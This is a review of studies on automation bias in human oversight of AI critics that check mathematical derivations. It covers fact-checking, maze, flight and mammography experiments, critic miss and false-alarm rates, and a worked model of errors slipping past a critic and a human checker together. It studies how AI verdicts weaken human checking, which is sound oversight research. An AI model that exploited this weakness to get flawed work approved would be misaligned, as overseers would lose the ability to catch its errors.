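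The AI was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to check facts. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, reasons about each claim and ends with a judgement of "accurate" or "inaccurate". The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, dropped the badly formatted runs and took the most common judgement. They used the share of runs that agreed with that judgement as the AI's confidence.

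On the full set, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, people working alone 75.1%, and a majority vote of several people 80.6% (the paper's appendix gives 84.7%). But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least sure, with a confidence of 62% or less, it was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote 71.3%.

Jain and colleagues then recruited ten separate groups of about 72 people each to rate the low-confidence sentences. One group had no help, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output and read warnings that it could be misleading. "Search results" means the AI's queries with links and snippets, and "evidence" means the verbatim quotations it selected from them. Confidence appeared as a label and a number, such as "low (65%)". In the debate version, raters saw two complete outputs supporting opposite judgements.

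| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7%, no clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3%, better | 79.3%, better | 64.0%, no clear change |
| Judgement | No clear change | Better | Lower, not significantly |
| Judgement and confidence | No clear change | Better | Worse |
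| Evidence, reasoning and judgement | 69.8%, no clear change | 86%, better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning, judgement and confidence | No clear change | 84%, better | Worse |
| Reasoning or confidence without a judgement (two groups) | No clear change | Better | Lower, not significantly |
| Debate | 64.9%, no clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

These are averages for individual raters, which is why unaided accuracy is lower here than the majority vote's 71.3%. The paper gives 69.3% for the unaided group in one caption, but 67.3% fits the other columns.

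Raters over-relied on the AI whenever its judgement came with reasons or a confidence level. Average accuracy can hide this, as it did when the AI gave evidence, reasoning and a judgement. This help raised accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was right. The overall accuracy of 69.8% implies that raters were right only about 45% of the time when the AI was wrong, a loss of about 16 points. The AI was right on six in ten of these sentences, so the gain and the loss nearly cancelled out.

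Of the conditions in these experiments, the judgement on its own is closest to a critic's bare verdict. On the sentences the AI got wrong, raters who saw it did worse than unaided raters, but the difference was not significant. This result doesn't show that a bare verdict is safe. Jain and colleagues report their estimate for this group as part of a range, which corresponds to a 16% to 29% reduction in the odds of a correct rating. The reduction for judgement with confidence was 30%, which was significant. The two versions may have done about the same harm, and groups of 72 people are too small to tell them apart.

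Only the combination of search results and evidence helped raters when the AI was right without hurting them when it was wrong. This may be because the quotations used as evidence do appear on the web pages, so they can be sound even when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from them. Raters also have to draw their own conclusion. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't separate bad evidence from a wrong conclusion, because it counts the AI as wrong whenever its final judgement was wrong, even if its evidence was good.

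The overall gain from evidence is less certain than it looks in the table, because its p-value of 0.023 was the best of nine comparisons with the unaided group. If none of the nine versions had any effect, at least one result that strong would still appear about one time in five.

Paying raters more for accuracy didn't solve the problem. In a further test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. On the sentences the AI got wrong, the bonus raised unaided raters' accuracy from about 61% to 67%. Raters who saw the evidence, reasoning and judgement still had only about a third of the unaided group's odds of being right on those sentences. The assisted raters weren't rushing, since every version of the assistant slowed people down.

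### Sending people only the doubtful cases

Jain and colleagues concentrated on sentences where the AI was unsure because they wanted to accept its judgement whenever its confidence was above 62% and ask people about the rest. This routing scored 89.3% over all 1,918 sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. The improvement is small because people rated only 15% of the sentences. When the raters also had the search results and evidence, the score rose to 91.3%.

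There are two reasons to discount that result a little. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they scored, which tends to make a rule look better than it is. And the raters with evidence could have taken part in earlier rounds, so some had more practice than the unaided raters.

In a later wave, Jain and colleagues drew on the same pool of people, who had become better at the task with practice. Unaided raters now got 74.1% of the 280 sentences right. Evidence no longer gave them a significant advantage, and routing scored 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with evidence. Showing raters the complete output, with judgement and confidence, now clearly reduced their accuracy, to 70.0%. The AI's judgements on these sentences were no better than before, but the raters had more right answers of their own to abandon. The complete output without the confidence level did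 not significantly reduce accuracy, though the estimate was also negative.

So help that suits beginners can hurt skilled raters. This is discouraging for mathematics, where developers look for raters with a lot of training.

Routing also misses errors that the AI makes with higher confidence. The AI got about 236 of the 1,918 sentences wrong, and only about 111 of those errors were among the 280 sentences that went to people. No person would have looked at the other 125 or so. If a developer routed derivations the same way, a flawed derivation that a critic approved on nearly every run would pass without a human check.

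### Teams that did worse than the AI

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether people could do better than always deferring to the model. People did worse in the first experiment and at best equally well in the second.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave their own answer, questioned a chatbot, and then answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the chatbot's direct answer was right on exactly three of each person's four, and told people that it was usually but not always right.

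People scored 55% on their own, barely better than chance, and 71% after talking to the chatbot. Copying its direct answers would have given them 75%. They did show some judgement, since their confidence, measured in log-odds, moved about half as far towards the chatbot's answer when that answer was wrong as when it was right.

Half of the participants first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. This made them less inclined to follow the chatbot, but they were not significantly more accurate overall (73%, against 69% for those without the arguments). An unplanned analysis found that the arguments made people more accurate on the questions the chatbot got wrong, which fits what Si and colleagues saw with paired explanations. Jain and colleagues' debate version gave no such benefit, although it didn't mislead raters either. Its raters read twice as much text as anyone else,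 and the researchers suspect that some of them ignored it.

People got the question right in 72 of the 192 cases where the chatbot's direct answer was wrong. In 20 of the 72, the chatbot had answered wrongly when the researchers asked it beforehand but supported the right answer when the participant asked. In most of the others, people had questioned it until it contradicted itself, or had pieced together the right answer from what it told them. Recchia and colleagues warn that this wouldn't work on a model whose mistaken beliefs are consistent. A critic that has overlooked the condition x ≥ 3 in a minimisation problem could answer questions about every line of the derivation without contradicting itself.

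For the second experiment, the researchers hired 106 freelancers and gave them more time. Each answered 48 questions of the same kind over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer by GPT-4, again right 75% of the time, and then had about 20 minutes to research the question online without using other AI tools. Half also got a list of points to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer.

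The list of suggested points didn't help. People with it scored 73% and people without it scored 74%. Experts had judged only about 40% of the points likely to put a non-expert on the right track. More worryingly, people were surer of GPT-4's answer after their research than before, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, and suspect that people who found support for any one of the model's claims became readier to believe its conclusion.

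Another ten people answered the same questions without AI and also averaged 73%. Their scores varied far more, from 50% to almost 90%, and two of them beat all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. The group was small and not randomly assigned, but these results are what one would expect if reading the model's answers pulled both weak and strong participants towards the model's own 75%, making the strong ones less accurate.

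These results also cast doubt on an earlier success. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people talking to a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model did worse. They think the teams may have done better mainly because people answered the questions they already knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This is a sensible way to combine their knowledge, but it doesn't involve checking the model's work, and it stops helping once the model knows everything the person knows.

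### From fact-checking to derivations

None of these experiments used derivations, and they differ from that case in ways that cut in both directions.

Wrong AI judgements probably also make raters less accurate when they check derivations. The effect doesn't seem limited to fact-checking, since raters followed wrong judgements on Gemini's sentences, claims about Neptune and Lojban grammar. The versions that misled people most gave reasons along with the judgement, so a critic that writes a fluent paragraph on why each step holds could well mislead raters more than one that prints only "correct".

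The benefit of showing evidence is harder to carry over from fact-checking to derivations. An AI can save a fact-checker the work of finding evidence, but the evidence for a derivation is its own steps, which are already on the screen. A critic that showed only evidence, without a verdict or critique, would therefore give the checker no help.

A critic could add a result that the checker can confirm without trusting the critic. For the derivation that wrongly put the minimum of x + 4/x at 4, this might be the expression's values at a few permitted points, or a reminder next to line 3 that the problem doesn't allow x = 2. These would serve the same purpose as the quotations did for Jain and colleagues' raters, but none of these experiments tested anything like them.

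The fact-checking AI searched the web whatever it concluded, so raters could sometimes find the truth in its quotations even when its judgement was wrong. A critic that wrongly approves a derivation probably gives raters less help, because it has usually failed to detect the missing condition and is unlikely to point it out.

The tasks also differ in the skill they require. Most people can tell whether a quotation about strawberries and vitamin C supports a sentence, but noticing that a lower bound is never reached depends on how much mathematics they know. Checkers who can't notice this are like Recchia and colleagues' participants, who were close to guessing before they saw the AI's answer and had little basis for questioning it. More skilled checkers more closely resemble Jain and colleagues' practised raters, who had more accuracy to lose.

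Si et al. and Jain et al. compare cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, but they don't separate false statements it accepted from true ones it rejected. These false approvals and false alarms may affect a checker quite differently. The code reviewers readily deleted bad complaints, which suggests that people resist false alarms better than false approvals.

The AI systems in these experiments are years old, and current critics make fewer mistakes. The mistakes that remain may be the ones that people are worst at catching. In both fact-checking experiments, unaided people were less accurate on the items that the AI got wrong (49% against 61% for Si and colleagues, and 61.5% against 71.3% for Jain and colleagues). If the same holds for derivations, the flaws a critic misses will tend to be hard for the checker to find too, even without the influence of a "correct" verdict.

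## Why does a verdict of "correct" stop people from reading the steps?

Checkers might accept a wrong verdict of "correct" for several reasons. Reading the steps takes effort, and people can take the lack of reported errors as a sign that the derivation is sound. They also tend to notice whatever supports a view they already hold. They may respect the critic's ability, or assume that someone else will catch the rare flaw. It matters which of these causes is at work, because hiding the verdict would remove only some of them.

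Nobody appears to have tested these causes on derivations shown with a critic's verdict. Most of the experiments recorded only what people decided, so the results usually don't show whether people skipped the evidence or read it and missed the problem.

### Checking costs more than it seems worth

The simplest explanation is that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of them right, and a simulated AI suggested an exit. The AI was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone (83.5% in pilot tests), but participants didn't know this.

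In a study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people solved mazes with suggestions from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants saw only the suggestion, which works like a critic's bare verdict because they could check it only by solving the maze. They accepted more wrong suggestions in 25-by-25 mazes than in 10-by-10 mazes. Other participants also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze, a path that crossed a wall whenever the AI was wrong. The drawing made no clear difference in these small and medium mazes, but in 50-by-50 mazes it led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions. The researchers conclude that an explanation helps when checking it is much easier than doing the task.

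In a second experiment, 170 more people got the path in words ("left, up, right"). They accepted more wrong suggestions than people with the drawing, and about as many as people with no explanation. A written path resembles a derivation because the reader has to check each step against the problem. In the minimisation of x + 4/x for x ≥ 3, the step to x = 2 breaks a constraint that appears only in the problem. Vasconcelos and colleagues also turned the drawn path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion, so people do reject an AI's answer when its mistake is obvious.

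Another 114 people solved large mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the experiment and 50 cents in the other. The higher bonus also led them to accept fewer wrong suggestions.

Part of the effect of maze size may instead come from participants who tried to solve a maze, got lost and fell back on the suggestion. Vasconcelos and colleagues counted every accepted wrong suggestion as over-reliance, even if the person would have got the maze wrong without help, and they left out medium and large mazes that all six of their test solvers had got right. People checking a hard derivation could also get lost and fall back on the verdict.

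In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) used a task closer to checking a derivation, because people had to answer "correct" or "incorrect". They showed 2,784 people ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had actually chosen the figures and planted the errors themselves.

Half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure incorrect. They accepted more of the wrong figures than the other participants did but rejected fewer of the correct ones, which made them slightly more accurate overall, at 68% against 66%. This gain disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. The extra work seems to have made people less willing to object in general, much as an agreeable conclusion did in Park and colleagues' experiment on moral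 reasoning.

A review form that requires reviewers to identify the faulty step and give a reason for each rejection, but lets them approve with one click, would probably have the same effect on derivations. Reviewers would let more errors through and reject fewer sound derivations. This could happen with or without a verdict on the screen.

Beck and colleagues' other two changes made no difference. The first three figures were all right for some people and all wrong for others, yet both groups judged the remaining seven equally well. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants didn't improve accuracy either. Beck and colleagues suggest that the bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach, or that people were already doing their best. The errors participants missed support the last suggestion. Participants caught 82% of the figures with a garbled digit and about 77%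 of those from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke the rules for what to count. A bonus doesn't teach people the rules, and a bonus for checking derivations should likewise help only with flaws the checker can see.

The experiment had no group without AI suggestions, so it can't show how many of the wrong figures people would have accepted from another source.

### Silence taken for safety

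Students in Skitka's study who had a monitoring aid missed far more events when it stayed silent than students who had no aid. They may have stopped watching the gauges without deciding to, rather than to save effort. They found the work just as hard as the other students did and said they tried just as hard. They were also no better at the steering task that ran throughout, which might have improved if they had attention to spare.

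Breast screening provides a closer parallel to a false approval. Some hospitals use software that marks suspicious features on mammograms, so an unmarked film is a bit like a derivation the critic has approved. In a standard analysis of a British trial, the software had no net effect on how many lesions readers detected. In a finer analysis, it helped or hurt depending on the reader's skill and the difficulty of the film.

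In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004), 20 film readers judged 60 sets of mammograms in an experiment on what happens when the software fails. Alberdi told AuntMinnieEurope, a radiology news site, "We found that the computer was biasing people's decisions." According to *Automation Bias in Medical Decision Making* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005), the software had sometimes marked the wrong part of a film that showed a cancer. An AI critic could similarly flag the notation in line 2 of a derivation and miss a false inference in line 4. The checker might then settle the complaint about notation and feel that they had done their job.

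Skitka wanted to know whether people in her flight experiments had failed to look at the gauges or had looked and dismissed them. She asked 70 students to imagine flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed engine 2 failing. Each student made 18 choices about which engine to shut down, each with a stated reliability for the computer and the gauges. They usually chose the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. A similar experiment with 69 students, set in a car, also found no overall preference for the computer. For half of those students, the computer reported no problem while the gauges showed an overheating engine.

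Skitka takes this as evidence that people in the simulator hadn't looked at the gauges. If she is right, a verdict of "correct" keeps checkers from reading the steps of a derivation, though they would give a flaw proper weight if they saw it. But her students had the conflicting evidence and its reliability printed in front of them, and their answers had no consequences.

There is also evidence that people sometimes defer to an AI even when their own judgment is correct. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists classified breast images and recommended what to do next while seeing an AI's estimate of the cancer risk. When they classified a case correctly despite a wrong estimate, they still changed their recommendation to fit the estimate 19.4% of the time. A checker could likewise notice a gap in a derivation, assume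 that the critic could fill it, and approve.

A critic's misses are also hard to learn from. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors*, point out that an aid's misses and false alarms affect people differently, and that it's unclear whether this is because one kind of error is more noticeable or because of trust. A checker who tests the critic's complaints will discover its false alarms, but will find its misses only by reading derivations it has approved. Checkers could therefore work with a critic for months and come to think that it never misses an error.

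### Reading to confirm

A checker may also read every step and miss the flaw because they are looking for reasons to agree. In the derivation for x + 4/x, such a checker would confirm on line 3 that 2 equals 4/2 and move on without going back to the condition x ≥ 3.

If people are saving effort, a verdict of "correct" should shorten the time they spend on a derivation, but if they are reading to confirm the verdict, they could spend as long as before and still find fewer flaws. Both patterns have turned up with other kinds of AI help. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, students judged highlighted solutions faster and caught fewer errors. In Jain and colleagues' study, raters took longer with every version of the assistant and still followed its wrong judgements.

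Recchia and colleagues' participants became more confident in wrong AI answers after researching them, as one would expect of people who read to confirm. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues saw a related effect in professional pilots on simulated flights. When describing their decisions afterwards, the pilots were likely to "remember" signs they would have expected to see but that never appeared. A checker might similarly recall verifying a condition that the derivation never mentions, so their own account of how carefully they read may be unreliable.

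An AI's output can also make people more confident in a judgement without making them look again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reassessed mammograms with an AI's output. When they changed their confidence but not their classification, they mostly said they trusted the AI more than their first judgement, which the paper suggests may be passive reassurance. When they changed the classification itself, they gave more varied reasons, including that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked.

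None of these studies compares how people read when they have an answer to confirm with how they read when they have none. Confirmation is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence from the flight simulator study, which included a group without the aid.

### Respect for the source

A proof is supposed to convince regardless of who wrote it. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos tested whether this holds in *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments*. They asked 190 research mathematicians and 194 undergraduates to rate how persuasive they found three arguments, from 0% to 100%. For each argument, readers were randomly assigned to be told who wrote it or not.

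Naming W. T. Gowers as the author of an informal argument about the digits of π raised its average rating by 8 percentage points. Naming J. E. Littlewood as the author of a picture argument for a fixed-point theorem raised mathematicians' ratings by 17 points but didn't raise students' ratings, and many of the students who commented said that a picture is not a proof. Readers rated a formal proof by induction from a textbook at about 80% whether or not they knew the source.

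The researchers suspected that the induction proof was too simple or that a textbook was not impressive enough, so they repeated the experiment with 71 mathematicians in the United States and a harder proof by George Pólya. His name made no difference either. In a third version, they asked 214 mathematicians to judge the claims using only the information in the arguments, but the names still raised the ratings of the two informal arguments.

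Inglis and Mejia-Ramos explain the pattern by proposing that authority affects only the doubt that remains after someone has read an argument. If a proof has already convinced the reader, the author's name adds little. Applied to derivations, this suggests that a critic's verdict would hardly change a checker's confidence in a short derivation they can follow completely, but would matter for long ones and for those that skip steps and leave the checker unsure. Because this effect would come after the reading, respect for the critic wouldn't explain why a checker doesn't read the steps.

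The experiments measured persuasion rather than checking, and all the arguments came from respected sources, so participants had no planted errors to catch. The authority was also the argument's author, whereas an AI critic is more like a referee. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos mention interviews in which some mathematicians said they might spend longer on a doubtful step before rejecting it if an expert rather than a student had written it. Respect for a source might therefore make people read more, but with the aim of justifying the step.

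Even experts often seem to have doubts after reading a proof. Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2014) argue that some mathematicians are sometimes strongly convinced by authority, and sometimes aren't fully convinced by proofs they have read.

People vary in how much authority they give an AI. About 1,200 of Beck and colleagues' participants answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week before the task. Those who viewed AI more favourably accepted more wrong figures, while the sceptics were more accurate. Attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. Because the study didn't assign these attitudes, it doesn't prove that making someone more sceptical would make them a better checker.

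### Rare flaws and shared responsibility

A person may feel less responsible for a derivation that a critic has already checked. In Skitka's first experiment, students who said that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and map missed more events (a correlation of about 0.44). The feeling may have made them careless, or students who had stopped looking may have given that explanation afterwards.

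Skitka had 48 students fly alone and 48 pairs fly together. The pairs missed as many unannounced events as the students flying alone, even though both members of each pair were responsible for watching the instruments. The co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, so they couldn't watch all the time, but a second reviewer of derivations would usually have other work too.

Telling people that they're accountable may not help either. When Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on professional pilots, it made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who felt accountable of their own accord were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, but the researchers added this analysis afterwards, and such pilots may just be more careful people.

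The rarity of flaws is a separate cause. If a critic is good, few of the derivations it approves are flawed, so a checker can read dozens without finding an error and stop expecting errors. This predicts that people will catch a smaller share of the remaining flaws as critics improve.

Laboratory studies often make errors more common than they are at work, which could hide this effect. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) examined the problem with a set of mammograms in which half the cases were cancers, far more than a screening clinic would see. The flight and maze experiments kept the aid's failure rate fixed, so they can't show whether people look less carefully as failures become rarer.

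### Warnings and experience

Skitka's second flight experiment also tested three ways of making people check the aid's directions. One group learned only that they could verify the directions, a second that they had to, and a third also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the students in each group saw the word "Verify" beside every direction.

Of the three measures, only teaching people about the errors helped, and only against commission errors. Students in that group followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong directions, compared with 3.31 for those who had to verify directions and 3.84 for those who could but didn't have to. Nothing reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Someone who has learned to distrust directions can check each one as it appears, but when no direction appears, nothing prompts a check. A verdict of "correct"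 appears on the screen, so a warning might help a checker more than it helped these students avoid omission errors, although the "Verify" prompts are a reason for doubt.

Experience protects people to some extent. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms that radiologists classified correctly.

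| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The study compared right and wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show how well they would have done without any suggestion.

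Experts did better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where an AI wrongly flagged aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels of the brain). Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI but only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both times. Each group had only 30 readings, and the AI's errors were false alarms, so the result doesn't show that experts would notice an aneurysm the AI missed.

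### Would hiding the verdict remove the cause?

The explanations make different predictions about what would happen if checkers couldn't see the verdict while they read.

| Cause | Would hiding the verdict help? |
|---|---|
| Effort | Partly. Checkers couldn't copy the verdict, but reading would take as long as before, so some might skim and approve |
| Silence taken for safety | Yes, unless checkers know that the critic would have stopped a flawed derivation from reaching them |
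| Reading to confirm | Yes, though a fluent derivation or a familiar answer could still give them something to confirm |
| Respect for the critic | Only while the verdict stays hidden, because it could still settle any doubt left after reading |
| Rare flaws | No, unless checkers also get the derivations that the critic rejected, which would make flaws more common |
| Shared responsibility | No, because checkers would still know that a critic was involved |

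The strongest evidence concerns how people respond when an aid stays silent, which is a reason to expect that hiding the verdict would help somewhat. But Skitka's comparison group had no aid, while a checker who can't see the verdict still knows that a critic exists. And if an organisation sends checkers only the derivations its critic has approved, they can infer the verdict without seeing it.

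## How many errors get past a critic and a human checker together?

The harm from a wrong verdict of "correct" depends on how often the critic approves a flawed derivation and how often the checker catches the flaw anyway. No published experiment seems to have measured both rates on the same derivations, but researchers have measured people and critics separately, and simple arithmetic gives an idea of how they would do together.

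### People on their own

Undergraduates miss many errors, even in short proofs. *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts* (Selden and Selden, 2003) reports interviews with eight students taking a first course on writing proofs. Each judged four arguments, written by earlier students, for the claim that if 3 divides n² then 3 divides n. Only one of the four was a proof. Another assumed that n = 3m and deduced that n² is a multiple of 3, which proves the converse. On first reading, four students accepted this argument and only two rejected it.

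Students at first rejected the three flawed arguments in 10 of 24 judgments (42%). The interviewer then asked questions and had them reread everything, without ever saying which arguments were proofs, and rejections rose to 18 of 24 (75%). Part of the gain came from a rule that "unsure" was not allowed as a final answer. Even so, the same students did much better on the same arguments once someone pressed them to keep looking, so a checker's detection rate depends a great deal on the circumstances.

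Research mathematicians do better on clear mistakes. Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, showed the same four arguments and two others to 18 first-year students and 12 mathematicians while a camera tracked their eyes. Three of the six had clear mistakes, and the mathematicians reliably rejected those, while the students did not. The two groups didn't differ significantly in total reading time, but students spent 55% of their time looking at formulae, compared with 45% for the mathematicians. The mathematicians were also more inclined to look back and forth between consecutive lines, as they would if they were working out why one line follows from another. Time spent on a derivation is therefore a poor guide to how well someone checked it.

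A detection rate is meaningful only for flaws that competent people agree are flaws, and mathematicians disagree on less clear-cut cases. The 12 in this study split six to six on an argument about the number e, partly over which facts a proof may take for granted. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, also found substantial disagreement when 109 research mathematicians judged one calculus argument. But Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, found that 94 mathematicians largely agreed about typical proofs and disagreed about a visual proof and a computer-assisted one.

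None of these readers had a critic's verdict or any other AI help. The 19 undergraduates in *Justified or Just Convincing?* did see AI output, but it came from the model that had answered the question, not from a critic. They judged answers to competition-style problems, half of which were wrong. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's written justification. Each percentage covers 152 judgements, so the gap is four judgements and could easily be chance. The safest reading is that the justifications didn't help these students, who were already good at the task. The justifications did help small AI models that had to judge without reasoning first, raising their accuracy from 55% to 85%. The students' percentages combine right and wrong answers, so we can't tell from them what share of the wrong answers the students caught.

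### Critics on their own

In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested critics on 888 model-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral-exam problems. Experts with PhD-level training had judged every proof, separating fatal errors from slips that a small correction would fix. Each critic gave a verdict with reasons, and another model compared the reasons with the experts' notes.

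| Critic | Flawed proofs approved (false approvals) | Sound proofs rejected (false alarms) | Flawed proofs rejected for the right reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26.7% | 21.1% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.0% | 33.1% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% | 6.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% | 35.0% |

These rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary derivations, because Kong and colleagues removed the easy cases. They had a smaller model judge each proof several times and kept only those on which its verdicts varied. The table doesn't include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

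A critic's error rates also depend on its prompt. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) gave six models three prompts for judging olympiad proofs. A strict prompt demanding step-by-step checking brought false approvals close to zero for most models, but it also made them reject many sound proofs. A critic's miss rate should therefore be reported with its false-alarm rate.

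One way to compare critics fairly is to fix the false-alarm rate and measure how many flawed proofs each one rejects. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) did this in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, using two deliberately weak models to imitate problems that are too hard for the critic. On research-level problems with false alarms capped at 5%, the open model gpt-oss-120b rejected 36% of flawed solutions when it voted repeatedly on each one. It rejected 58% when it first listed possible errors in the whole solution and in smaller and smaller pieces of it, then judged each suspected error separately. Extra training in judging suspected errors raised this to 62%, so the model still approved 38% of the flawed solutions.

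In research-level mathematics, it can be debatable whether a critic's objection is a false alarm. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, a specialised critic accepted 8 of 11 sound proofs and objected to the other three because they relied on unstated conventions. One of the three divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix. The problem's wording allowed those entries to be zero, but experts in the area normally take them to be positive.

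In *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026), one copy of GPT-5.5 Pro wrote and revised proofs for a challenge of unpublished research problems, and another copy acted as critic. Expert referees then graded the submissions. On one problem, the critic accepted a solution that the referees rejected because it rested on a technical claim that the cited papers didn't prove. On another, it rejected every version of a solution that the referees judged correct, subject to minor revisions. Schmitt and colleagues say the critic helped keep out incorrect solutions on almost all the problems, but they analysed only nine, too few to estimate a rate.

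### Combining the two

Three rates determine how many flaws get past the pair.

- m is the critic's miss rate, the share of flawed derivations it approves.
- a is the checker's detection rate after an approval, the share of those wrongly approved derivations that the checker rejects anyway.
- r is the checker's detection rate after a rejection, the share of correctly rejected derivations that the checker also rejects.

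A flawed derivation can get through in two ways. The critic approves it and the checker misses the flaw, which happens with probability m(1 − a), or the critic rejects it and the checker overrules the critic, which happens with probability (1 − m)(1 − r). The chance that it gets through is the sum:

m(1 − a) + (1 − m)(1 − r)

If the checker ignores the critic, a and r both equal the checker's unaided detection rate, u, and the formula reduces to 1 − u, the checker's unaided miss rate.

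Suppose 200 of 1,000 derivations are flawed. The critic misses 25% of the flawed ones, close to GPT-5.5's rate in the table, and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones, about half GPT-5.5's rate. An unaided checker catches 60% of flaws, a rate between the students' first and final results in Selden and Selden's interviews. Assume for now that r = 1, so the checker never overrules a correct rejection.

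The critic rejects 150 of the flawed derivations and approves 50. It also rejects 80 sound ones and approves 720. The number of flawed derivations that get through depends on how the checker treats the approved ones.

| Arrangement | Detection after approval (a) | Flawed derivations that get through |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | – | 80 |
| Checker always follows the critic | 0% | 50 |
| Approval makes the checker less careful | 20% | 40 |
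| Checker reads as if there were no verdict | 60% | 20 |

In the example, a checker who always follows the critic lets through 25% of the flawed derivations, while an unaided checker lets through 40%. In general, the checker who always follows the critic lets through a fraction m and the unaided checker lets through 1 − u, so always following the critic is better whenever the critic's miss rate is below the checker's own. With Claude Opus 4.8's miss rate of 62.1%, a checker who always followed the critic would let through 124 flawed derivations, compared with 80 without a critic.

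An organisation that compared checkers before and after it introduced the critic would find that missed errors had fallen from 80 to 40, and might wrongly conclude that automation bias wasn't a problem. The critic's 150 correct rejections account for the improvement. Of the 50 flawed derivations that the critic approved, a checker who read them independently would catch 30, but a checker who reads less carefully because of the verdict catches 10. To measure those 20 extra misses, the organisation would have to compare the pair with the same checker and critic when the verdict doesn't influence the reading, rather than with an unaided checker.

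Independent reading takes time. Only 6.5% of the 770 approved derivations are flawed, and a checker who reads all 770 with full care finds one error for every 26 derivations. A detection rate of 20% might even result from a sensible choice, since a checker would reach it by reading a third of the approved derivations properly and accepting the rest unread. We can't tell from the number of missed errors whether the checker skimmed everything or read a sample well.

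The share of approved derivations that are flawed also depends heavily on the base rate. Given Pandit and colleagues' 72 olympiad solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, 68 of them flawed, the same critic would approve about 17 of the flawed solutions and 3 or 4 of the sound ones, so more than four in five approved solutions would be wrong. Nie and colleagues give a formula for the number of approved derivations a person must read for each sound one. If p is the share of derivations that are sound, m is the critic's miss rate and f is its false-alarm rate, the number is 1 + (1 − p)m / (p(1 − f)). This is 1.07 for the 1,000 derivations and 5.7 for the olympiad solutions.

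The assumption that r = 1 is generous. Reviewers readily deleted CriticGPT's comments, and a checker will sometimes dismiss a correct complaint. If this happens with one in ten correct rejections, another 15 flawed derivations get through. It is more likely when the critic rejects a flawed derivation for a bad reason, because a checker who finds the complaint groundless may approve the derivation. In Kong and colleagues' test, about a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections came with reasons that didn't match the experts'. A checker can guarantee r = 1 by accepting every rejection without testing it, but in the example that would throw out 80 sound derivations.

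### When both miss the same errors

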